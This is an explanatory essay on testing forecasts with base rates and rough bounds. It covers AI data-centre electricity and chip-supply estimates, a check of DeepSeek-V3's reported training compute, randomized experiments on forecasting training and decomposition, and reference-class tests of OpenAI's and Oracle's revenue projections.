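It called its assumptions conservative, meaning that they favoured the forecasts it was testing. That is the right way to build a bound, because a claim that fails under generous assumptions would also fail under realistic ones. Taking the lowest forecasts was generous, but the growth rates may not have been. They were faster than the chip industry's recent average, but they came largely from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones and cars. AI chip production can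 grow much faster by taking a larger share of the industry's output.

### Chip sales since the test

Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of the main AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports. The table compares its figures for the first nine months of 2025 with London Economics' projection for the whole year. Both power totals include London Economics' allowance for the rest of the facility, which roughly doubles the figure for the chips alone.

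| | London Economics, all of 2025 | Epoch AI, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Nvidia and its direct rivals | 5.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei | Not counted | 4.1 million |
| Average power of an Nvidia or AMD chip | About 740 watts | About 1,000 watts |
| Data-centre power that all the chips require | 7.7 GW | 11.2 GW |

London Economics' total was about right for the companies it counted, since 3.6 million chips in nine months is a rate of 4.8 million a year. This was partly luck, because a high starting point made up for a low growth rate. London Economics started from 3.76 million Nvidia chips in 2023 and assumed 19 percent growth. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million AI chips in 2023 and nearly three times as many, 3.8 million, in 2024. The two counts for 2023 probably cover different products.

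The larger errors were in the power assumed for each chip and in leaving out companies such as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and use them in large numbers. London Economics' estimate of power per chip matches a 700-watt processor in 2023, such as Nvidia's H100, with power growing 3 percent a year after that. Nvidia was already selling 1,400-watt processors in 2025.

These two corrections alone change the result. If chip sales stayed at their 2025 rate through 2030, they would support about 89 GW of new demand worldwide, and the US would have to account for 64 percent of it to match the forecasts. The US share of supply also looks larger than London Economics assumed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. The US share of the electricity may be somewhat lower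 if the US gets the more efficient chips.

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the electricity needed to run newly sold chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 / 1.4). London Economics had assumed a factor of 1.13 for 2026. If 2026 follows the trend, chips sold in 2025 and 2026 will need about 42 GW, two-thirds of what London Economics expected for all six years.

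Chip supply is therefore not a good reason to reject the utilities' forecasts, and rejecting them on that ground was an error even if they turn out to be wrong. According to Ostrovsky, continuing the trend would take US AI data centres to 100 GW by the end of the decade, well above the 65 GW that London Economics thought impossible. If those data centres drew about 20 GW at the end of 2025, the increase would cost about $3.2 trillion at Goldman's prices, or $640 billion a year for five years, which is only slightly more than US AI investment in 2026.

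### How one data centre enters several forecasts

The forecasts may still be too high because they count some data centres more than once. A developer can build a data centre in two or three years, but power plants and transmission lines often take longer. The developer therefore asks several utilities how soon they could supply electricity and what it would cost, but intends to build at only one site. Each utility adds the request to its queue, which feeds into its forecast.

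Applying to a utility for power costs little, and customers only later sign a contract to pay for a minimum amount of electricity, typically 50 to 85 percent of the capacity they requested. In a filing quoted by London Economics, public interest groups said that PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, cannot check whether two utilities have counted the same project. A former Google engineering director told the trade publication Utility Dive that developers file five to ten requests for every data centre they build.

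Utilities know this and give early applications less weight, but they have little experience to base the weights on. Suppose developers plan ten data centres of 1 GW each and apply to four utilities for each one. The queues hold 40 GW. If every utility counts its applications at half their size, the forecasts add up to 20 GW, twice what the developers will build. The correct weight is one quarter, but no single utility can work that out from its own queue.

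A utility also has limited reason to be sceptical. Regulators usually let it earn a return on what it builds, and if the data centres never arrive, its other customers bear much of the cost.

In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on applicants, and its queue fell from 30 to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The drop is good evidence that many applications were speculative. It doesn't show how many were duplicates, since stricter terms can also drive away a developer with a single real project. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining 13 GW will be built.

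The gap is smaller for utilities' forecasts, because utilities have already discounted their queues. Utilities projected 90 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030, compared with about 65 GW from independent analysts, according to a comparison by the consultancy Grid Strategies reported in Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*. Grid Strategies also found that utilities expected new customers' average demand to be 96 percent of their peak, which its vice president John Wilson called unrealistic. If that percentage is too high, forecasts of total electricity use will be too high even if the forecast of peak demand is right. At 80 percent, the same data centres would use about a sixth less electricity over a year.

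The utilities' figure is about 38 percent above the independent one. That gap is large enough to mislead someone deciding whether to build a power plant, but far too small to show that the boom isn't real. Wilson still expected very large growth, though perhaps some years later than forecast.

*Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a March 2026 guide for regulators by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and the group GridLab, recommends examining the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth. It reports that data centres used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, up from about 2 percent in 2020. The guide treats duplicate applications as an open question and says that demand for computing and the efficiency of data centres are also uncertain. It also warns against the well-documented tendency to overestimate how much energy computing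 uses.

Rejecting a correct forecast also does harm. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a public power agency in Washington State began five nuclear plants in the 1970s because forecasters expected electricity demand to keep growing 7 percent a year, as it had for 20 years. The growth stopped, the agency finished only one plant, and it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. In August 2020, by contrast, California's planners underestimated demand during a heat wave, and nearly half a million people lost power.

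### Checking a training claim

Arithmetic can also show that a claim about the cost of training an AI model is wrong. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its model DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that training cost about $5.6 million, and OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 was nearly 3,000 times as high.

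A standard approximation gives the number of calculations needed to train a language model:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are those in the training text. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more calculations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so we count only the 37 billion active ones. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

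6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

2.79 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds

Dividing the first result by the second gives about 327 trillion calculations per second for each chip. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of about 990 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers, and did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. The implied speed is 33 percent of the 16-bit peak and 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. These percentages are believable because chips never reach their peak in training, where they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

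Even at the full 8-bit speed, the training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, so any lower claim would have been impossible. DeepSeek's figure is six times that minimum, so it passes, but a figure half as large would pass too. The check shows that the reported numbers are consistent with one another, but not that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly.

The more common mistake was to treat $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, though DeepSeek's share may differ.

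| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | $5.6 million |
| Renting chips for all research, if the final run was a quarter of it | $22 million |
| Buying 2,000 H800 chips, enough to finish the final run in 58 days | $60 million |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of $30,000 per H800 and leaves out servers and the building. None of the rows includes salaries. All three figures can be correct, but comparing the first with another company's total spending makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

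The same arithmetic works for larger models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, that is about 425 million GPU-hours, or three months on 200,000 chips. This is plausible, since AI companies now train with hundreds of thousands of chips. The six-times formula alone underestimates the total for recent models, because these models also learn by generating and scoring their own answers.

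### How a bound fails

An electricity shortage wouldn't by itself refute a forecast of rapid growth in computing, because hardware is becoming more energy-efficient. If efficiency continues to improve by 40 percent each year, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could increase its computing power more than fivefold in five years by replacing its chips.

Supply forecasts can also track the wrong bottleneck. London Economics relied partly on projections for silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a processor, so slow growth in wafers was no reason to expect slow growth in AI chips.

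Growth rates also depend on the unit. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Sales figures also overstate the number of chips in use, because installation takes time. By the end of 2025 companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

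An analyst can guard against such errors by calculating how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the result. London Economics found that the forecasts would require 90 percent of the world's chips, and thought the United States could expect 50 percent at most. The forecasts would have passed if chip supply were 1.8 times as large as it assumed. Output growth of 27 percent a year after 2024, instead of about 9 percent, would have produced that supply. An order-of-magnitude bound is too rough to justify rejecting forecasts over a factor of 1.8.

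## Controlled experiments on base rates, estimation and comparison

London Economics' bound on chip supply failed and Epoch AI's cash-flow trend held up, but a few such cases can't show whether outside-view checks make people more accurate in general. Controlled experiments are a better test. Researchers randomly assign people to use a check or work without one, so that the groups differ in skill and effort only by chance, and then compare their errors. Psychologists have tested several checks this way, mostly on questions about politics or quantities from an almanac.

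### An hour of forecasting lessons

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored tournaments in which university teams competed to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and gave them 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to either a short course in probabilistic reasoning or no course. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results.

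In a course that took less than an hour, forecasters learned to find comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, and use them to work out base rates. They also learned to average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, another group took a course on scenarios and learned to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases.

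The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is still better.

| Year and course | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
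| 4, expanded | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the outcome that happens a probability of about 54.2 percent scores 0.42, and one who gives it about 56.4 percent scores 0.38. That change is small in any single forecast but larger relative to the differences between people. The gap between trained and untrained groups was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of individual forecasters' scores, which is a good result for an hour of training.

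The groups in the table are no longer fully random, because Chang and colleagues counted only volunteers who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. If weaker forecasters had found the course boring and left, the trained group would have looked better even if nobody had learned anything. Returning volunteers also stayed in the same group. In year 3, training improved the scores of returning forecasters by 9 percent, but those of newcomers by only 3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

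The scenario course worked about as well as the probability course, although its steps did not include finding a base rate. The randomized result therefore supports a short course in careful forecasting, but base rates may explain only part of the gain. Extra effort may explain some of it too. In year 3, trained forecasters averaged 4.3 forecasts per question, and untrained ones averaged 1.9. Chang and colleagues found signs that more frequent forecasting explained part of the improvement in years 1 and 3, but no clear signs of this in years 2 and 4.

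A forecaster can also get a better average score while being worse at telling which surprising events will happen. Suppose that 5 of 100 such events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 5 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.0475 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. Another forecaster, who can partly tell the events apart, gives 40 percent to the five that will happen and 20 percent to the rest, and scores 0.056. The first forecaster's score is 15 percent better, a larger gain than training produced in any year.

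In *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The better resolution suggests that forecasters didn't just become more cautious. But the result is an average over all the questions, so it doesn't show how training affected forecasts of the few outcomes that nearly everyone thought unlikely.

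### Which lessons went with accuracy

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Chang and colleagues then compared the accuracy of forecasts with different principles ticked. The principles were not randomly assigned, so the results are correlations.

Forecasts that cited comparison classes were the most accurate, with an average score of 0.17 on a scale adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Trained forecasters averaged 0.37 when they ticked no box, and the untrained group averaged 0.49. Forecasters cited comparison classes in fewer than 9 percent of explanations, even though this was the first principle on the list.

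Another of the ten principles shows how misleading such correlations can be. Forecasts that cited a post-mortem, a look back at earlier successes and failures, had by far the worst average score, 1.04. Chang and colleagues think this is probably because people usually conduct a post-mortem after a bad forecast. Similarly, forecasts that cited comparison classes may have scored well partly because better forecasters were more likely to tick that box.

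The pre-war intelligence on Iraq illustrates how a comparison class works. US agencies stated with high confidence in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a commission later found that it had none. Chang and colleagues estimate that 26 of 194 countries, or 13 percent, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including 3 of the 18 in the Middle East. Starting from 3 in 18, an analyst needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 95 to reach 95 percent confidence, which should have made the agencies pause. But the worldwide base rate counted just as strongly against a claim about any of the 26 countries that had such weapons, so it was a reason to examine the evidence and could not replace it.

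### What forecasters wrote

People often misremember how they reached a judgment, so checklists they fill in themselves are a weak measure of their reasoning. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, instead examined forecasters' written explanations. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster reasoned from Kim Jong-un's need for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017, a first step toward a base rate.

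Karvetski and colleagues trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The program learned to detect words such as "average", "past" and "year", and scored each new explanation from 0 to 1. The scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so they were a noisy but usable measure.

In a 2019 tournament, 485 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote 27,507 explanations of their forecasts. Forecasters whose explanations scored higher for using comparison classes were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, which covered 69,263 forecasts. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of comparison classes is associated with about 3 percent of the variance in accuracy in the first set and 10 percent in the second.

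Much of the link between comparison classes and accuracy could reflect diligence. In the 2019 data, the comparison-class score had a correlation above 0.7 with the length of an explanation, and people who write more may also do more research. But length alone predicted accuracy less well, with a correlation of 0.12. Willingness to weigh opposing arguments predicted accuracy about as well as comparison classes did, with correlations of 0.20 in the 2019 data and 0.28 in the earlier data.

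The project's random assignments add some causal evidence. Training raised the comparison-class score by 0.02, from about 0.17, after allowing for length. Training therefore seems to have changed people's reasoning as well as their accuracy, but this does not prove that the change in reasoning caused the gain in accuracy.

In one year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their explanations followed the course's guidelines. This raised the comparison-class score by the same 0.02 and added 21 words to the average explanation, but it improved accuracy less than half as much as training did. Rewarding people for mentioning base rates apparently produces more mentions without as much of the benefit. Organizations that require an outside-view paragraph in their reports may have the same problem.

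Even these comparisons are only partly random, because few volunteers wrote enough explanations to qualify for the analysis. In year 1 the project assigned roughly 200 people to each group, but the analysis includes only 14 untrained and 9 trained forecasters who worked alone. The project chose the "superforecasters" for their past accuracy, not at random.

### Breaking an estimate into parts

Analysts usually set order-of-magnitude bounds by multiplying several quantities, as when they multiply users by monthly fees to estimate revenue. Psychologists call this decomposition. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, and the other estimated their parts. Decomposition improved the answers, especially where people knew little about the subject.

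MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, examined when breaking an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate ten quantities directly or in parts. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low. If the true value is 100, an estimate of 50 or 200 has an error ratio of 2.

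| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct estimate | Error ratio, estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1933 or 1993, depending on the source's dating | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
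| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The article dates the bank failures to 1993, but a figure of about 4,000 fits the banking crisis of 1933.

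Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. The improvement was statistically clear for the area of the US, car accidents and wheat. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain in accuracy for large quantities, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them, which is a better way to compare ratios, gives a typical gain of about fourfold. By the same method, decomposition made the typical error for small quantities about 1.5 times as large.

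The arithmetic of errors explains the pattern. If a person's estimates of two parts are each typically wrong by a factor f, and the errors have a correlation r, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

f^√(2 + 2r)

With f = 3 and unrelated errors, the product is off by a factor of about 4.7. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 30, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 2. If the errors always point the same way, r is 1 and the factor rises to 9. London Economics' chip estimate had this problem, because it assumed too little power per chip and left out several large suppliers, and both errors lowered the total.

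MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend decomposition only if people are very unsure of the answer, the answer probably has at least seven digits, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The immigration question did not meet the last condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Their typical estimate of the US population was wrong by a factor of nearly two. An analyst can look up the population, so a real check should estimate that part more accurately than the volunteers did.

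Decomposition did not make estimates precise. Across the ten questions, 11 percent of direct estimates and 9 percent of decomposed ones came within 10 percent of the true value, while participants had expected 39 and 33 percent to do so. The method mainly removed very large errors, which is the purpose of an order-of-magnitude bound. The researchers wrote the breakdowns, so the experiment shows little about whether people can find a good one themselves.

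Experts in estimation can still misplace a decimal point. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article gave the number of cards people sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the mistake without comment. Dividing 66.5 billion by the world's population at the time, about four billion, would have exposed the error, since it implies 16 cards per person.

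### Using similar cases

Some forecasts concern a decision by a few people, sometimes with only a handful of comparable cases. Unaided experts forecast these decisions poorly. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts, and found that the experts' forecasts were little better than guesses.

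Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a more formal procedure in which experts describe similar past conflicts and an administrator derives a forecast from this information. Separating these jobs makes it harder for an expert to settle on a prediction and then look for precedents that support it. The experts' unaided forecasts were right 32 percent of the time, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

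Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. But the study did not assign that experience, so these experts may have been better forecasters for other reasons. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many people forecast each one. A method that happens to suit one conflict can gain up to 12.5 percentage points in average accuracy from that conflict alone.

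Investors and film studios usually have many more past cases to draw on. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested whether using them is better. In a study of private-equity decisions, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. A second study, of film revenue, tested similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgments about how closely each past case resembles the new one. It produced better forecasts than regression on a film's measurable features.

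A simple version of the idea is a weighted average:

forecast = (s₁ × outcome₁ + s₂ × outcome₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Each s is a past case's similarity to the new one. Suppose three past films earned $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted forecast is $57.5 million, while the plain average is $100 million. The weights stop one blockbuster from dominating the estimate, but they would also keep the forecast low if the new film became a blockbuster for reasons that its similarity ratings missed.

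McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a private-equity team that forecast the return on a current investment step by step, with a median answer of about 50 percent. The team then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This kind of comparison can expose optimism, but only the investment's eventual return could show which figure was closer.

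The head of a film studio told McKinsey that he normally used one past film to forecast revenue, and had never used more than two. Building a larger reference class doesn't have to take long. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer working alone, took a little over 36 hours to compile 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the war in Iraq.

McKinsey Quarterly also uses the outside view to explain why EMI, the music company, failed in medical scanners. EMI developed the CT scanner in the 1970s and tried to build a medical business around it, but competitors with established sales networks overtook the company. EMI's managers might have seen the risk if they had looked at other companies entering unfamiliar markets. The scanner was a great success, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, won a Nobel Prize. Anyone who used the same comparison to predict that CT scanning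 would fail would have been wrong, because they would have judged a technology by the record of companies. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where a company can run out of money while its technology spreads.

### Familiar comparisons for numbers in the news

Readers of news stories rarely build a reference class, but a writer can put a comparison beside a number. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) tested short comparison sentences, called perspectives, that used ratios, rankings or a change of units. They ran three randomized online experiments with more than 3,200 participants. Participants who saw perspectives were substantially better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not read, and noticing when the researchers had altered a number.

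The ability to notice altered numbers matters most for checking claims. A reader who learns that US AI investment in 2026 is $581 billion may not notice if a newspaper prints million instead of billion. The mistake is obvious when the figure is given per US resident, because it would be $1.70 instead of about $1,700. A doubled figure would be much harder to spot, since $3,400 per resident sounds about as believable as $1,700. Readers also can't use a comparison to tell whether Goldman Sachs estimated the $581 billion correctly.

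Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) found in *To Put That in Perspective* that comparisons such as "about the size of Texas" improved people's comprehension of countries' areas and populations for up to six weeks. They used US states that people knew well, but it is harder to find a familiar object worth half a trillion dollars.

Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, took on sums of money. They compared three ways to produce a comparison automatically:

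| Method | Comparison for $100 million |
|---|---|
| Divide by the US population | About $0.30 per person |
| Use an object that online workers suggested | About the cost of a high-end private jet |
| Match the subject of the story | About 0.01% of the US military budget, or 0.02% of Walmart's annual revenue |

Participants acted as editors and chose among the comparisons to make news articles more readable. Dividing by population did about as well on average as the far more complicated subject-matching method, and both beat the suggested objects. Offering all three worked best because different comparisons suited different people and stories. Cao and colleagues tested which comparisons people preferred, but did not measure whether readers then caught more errors. An editor may well prefer a comparison that is vivid and misleading.

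All the comparisons in the table are correct, but 30 cents sounds trivial and a private jet sounds extravagant. A writer can make AI spending look small by dividing it by the world's population, or huge by dividing it by a teacher's salary. The experiments support giving readers a comparison, but the writer still has to choose one that bears on the claim. For a claim that a company can afford its commitments, the relevant comparison is its cash flow.

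### Telling language models to use base rates

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers tested 38 prompts on four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each with a minimal instruction to make a forecast. Most of the prompts made almost no difference. Those that mentioned base rates helped slightly, while instructions to reason by Bayes' theorem made forecasts considerably worse.

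A possible explanation for that last result is that Bayes' theorem, though correct, needs a likelihood ratio, and a poorly chosen one can move a forecast far from a sensible starting point. The same could happen to a person who applies the formula to guesses. The models date from 2024, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in current systems, which reason at length before answering and may look up base rates without being told.

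### When the checks helped, and on what questions

The checks helped most when people had little idea of the answer. Decomposition greatly improved guesses about car accidents that were off by a factor of 93, but slightly worsened estimates of the number of presidents, which people nearly knew. Large sums of money and amounts of computing power are therefore good subjects for a check, because few readers have a sense of their scale and many of the component figures are public. A specialist who already knows a company's revenue to within a few percent gains little from multiplying rough guesses.

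Analogies worked best for experts who had lived through something similar, and decomposition failed when people knew as little about the parts as about the whole. These findings are less encouraging for forecasts of when AI will reach a new capability, because nobody has direct experience of a close precedent, and breaking the date into stages helps only if someone can estimate the stages better than the date.

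None of these human experiments tested forecasts of a fast-changing technology. MacGregor and Armstrong used almanac figures, Lovallo and colleagues used investments and films, and Green and Armstrong used conflicts. Of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, 279 were about politics and international relations and only 15 were about technology. The two technology questions they give as examples concern a nuclear accident and a deal between Italian telecommunications companies, neither of which depends on how quickly a technology improves.

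This gap could matter a great deal, because the tournaments favoured forecasters who looked backwards. Karvetski and colleagues found that more accurate forecasters wrote more about the past and less about the future. The average question in 2019 stayed open for 97 days, a period in which most governments stay in office and most wars continue. By contrast, You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first 90 days of 2026.

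## Records of company growth

Company accounts are a closer guide to AI revenue than tournament questions are, and US public companies have reported their sales every year for decades. In February 2026, Mauboussin and Callahan used these records to test OpenAI's projection of $145 billion in revenue for 2029, which would require sales to grow 108 percent a year from 2024.

One dataset covers 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars. OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion falls in that range. Sales grew by an average of 7.0 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. No company's sales grew by as much as 108 percent a year.

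Many of these periods overlap, and the sample has only 2,229 separate companies, with an average of 8.5 periods each. The estimated chance of an outcome that has never happened depends on whether we count periods or companies.

| Sample | Number | Upper limit by the rule of three | Estimate by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| Separate companies | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.04% |

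Mauboussin and Callahan put the chance below 0.1 percent by either rule. Counting companies raises the upper limit to 0.13 percent, but that assumes that companies grow independently. If their growth had a correlation of just 0.01, the 2,229 companies would count as only about 96 independent ones under the formula for correlated cases, and the limit would rise to 3 percent. That formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to extremes, so the range should be wide.

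The sample also leaves out private and foreign companies. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) lists ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as growing from $1 billion in revenue in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023, which is about 115 percent a year. Including ByteDance might have raised the count above zero, though it doesn't make OpenAI's projection likely.

### Two more forecasts without a precedent

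Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the test starting from OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The company's forecast of $200 billion for 2030 required growth of 72.7 percent a year. They also tested Oracle's forecast that its cloud computing revenue would rise from $10 billion in the fiscal year ending May 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030.

| Forecast | Growth needed per year | Starting sales of the reference class | Five-year periods | Periods that matched it |
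|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024–2029 | 108% | $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030 | 72.7% | $10–15 billion | Almost 3,700 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030 | 72.7% | At least $6.5 billion | More than 16,400 | 0 |
| Oracle's cloud business, 2025–2030 | 75% | $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 0 |

They found no company with starting sales of $5.6 billion or more that had grown at Oracle's rate. The unusual cut-offs of $5.6 billion and $6.5 billion suggest that slightly smaller companies have grown this fast. OpenAI has since made its target harder. Ghaffary reports a forecast of more than $280 billion for 2030, which requires growth of about 85 percent a year.

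Mauboussin and Callahan point out that the Oracle test compares one division with whole companies. The cloud business was 17 percent of Oracle's $57.4 billion in sales. If the rest of Oracle stays the same size, the forecast implies growth of about 30 percent a year for the whole company. That is rare for a company so large, but it has happened, so the forecast looks very ambitious for Oracle as a whole rather than unprecedented, as it does for the cloud business alone.

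Oracle also had signed contracts to support its forecast, and Mauboussin and Callahan accept these as a reason to forecast growth above the base rate. They weigh the contracts against the cost of building the data centres, possible delays and the risk that customers fail to pay. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the Stargate data-centre programme, so the two forecasts could easily fail together.

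### Why 9.5 standard deviations is not a probability

OpenAI's projected growth is 101 percentage points above the average for its class, or 9.5 standard deviations of 10.6 points each. Under a normal curve, the chance of a result at least that far above average is about 1 in 10²¹, but a sample of 2,229 companies is too small to establish a probability that low.

The normal curve already fails at growth rates about half OpenAI's projected 108 percent. Mauboussin and Callahan note that about 0.1 percent of the companies grew by 55 to 60 percent a year, which is about 19 cases in 18,897 periods. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts 0.05 cases, which is too low by a factor of nearly 400. The error must be far larger at 108 percent, but it can't be measured because the records contain no cases at that rate.

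The figure of 9.5 is still useful as a measure of distance. It shows that OpenAI is claiming more than a place in the top few percent of its class.

### Reasons to raise the estimate

One of Mauboussin and Callahan's two reasons for going above the base rate is how quickly people adopted ChatGPT. It reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook. They add that many users pay nothing.

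The other is OpenAI's growth of about 250 percent in 2025, far above the average rate it needs. But growth rates vary less among larger companies, so a strong first year makes the remaining years easier only up to a point. Growth also costs money, which investors have to keep supplying whatever customers eventually pay. They cite expected negative free cash flow of $17 billion for 2026, and by December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion, according to a report relayed by Forlini.

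Readers of the February study questioned its choice of reference class and its treatment of inflation and new technologies. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), the May follow-up, accepts that base rates change and that past results don't make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable. It adds, as a reason for optimism, that companies whose main assets are intangible, such as software, have shown they can grow fast.

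The follow-up also gives two reasons for caution. There have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, so the original class already contains companies that sold them. And most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies, which adds the acquired company's sales all at once. A class limited to companies that grew by selling more of their own products would have an even slower record.

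### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Epoch AI made a simpler comparison in October 2025, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws for both its AI models*. Epoch looked for US companies whose annual sales had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years, and found seven in the past half-century. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI was reportedly forecasting $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, about three years after passing $10 billion.

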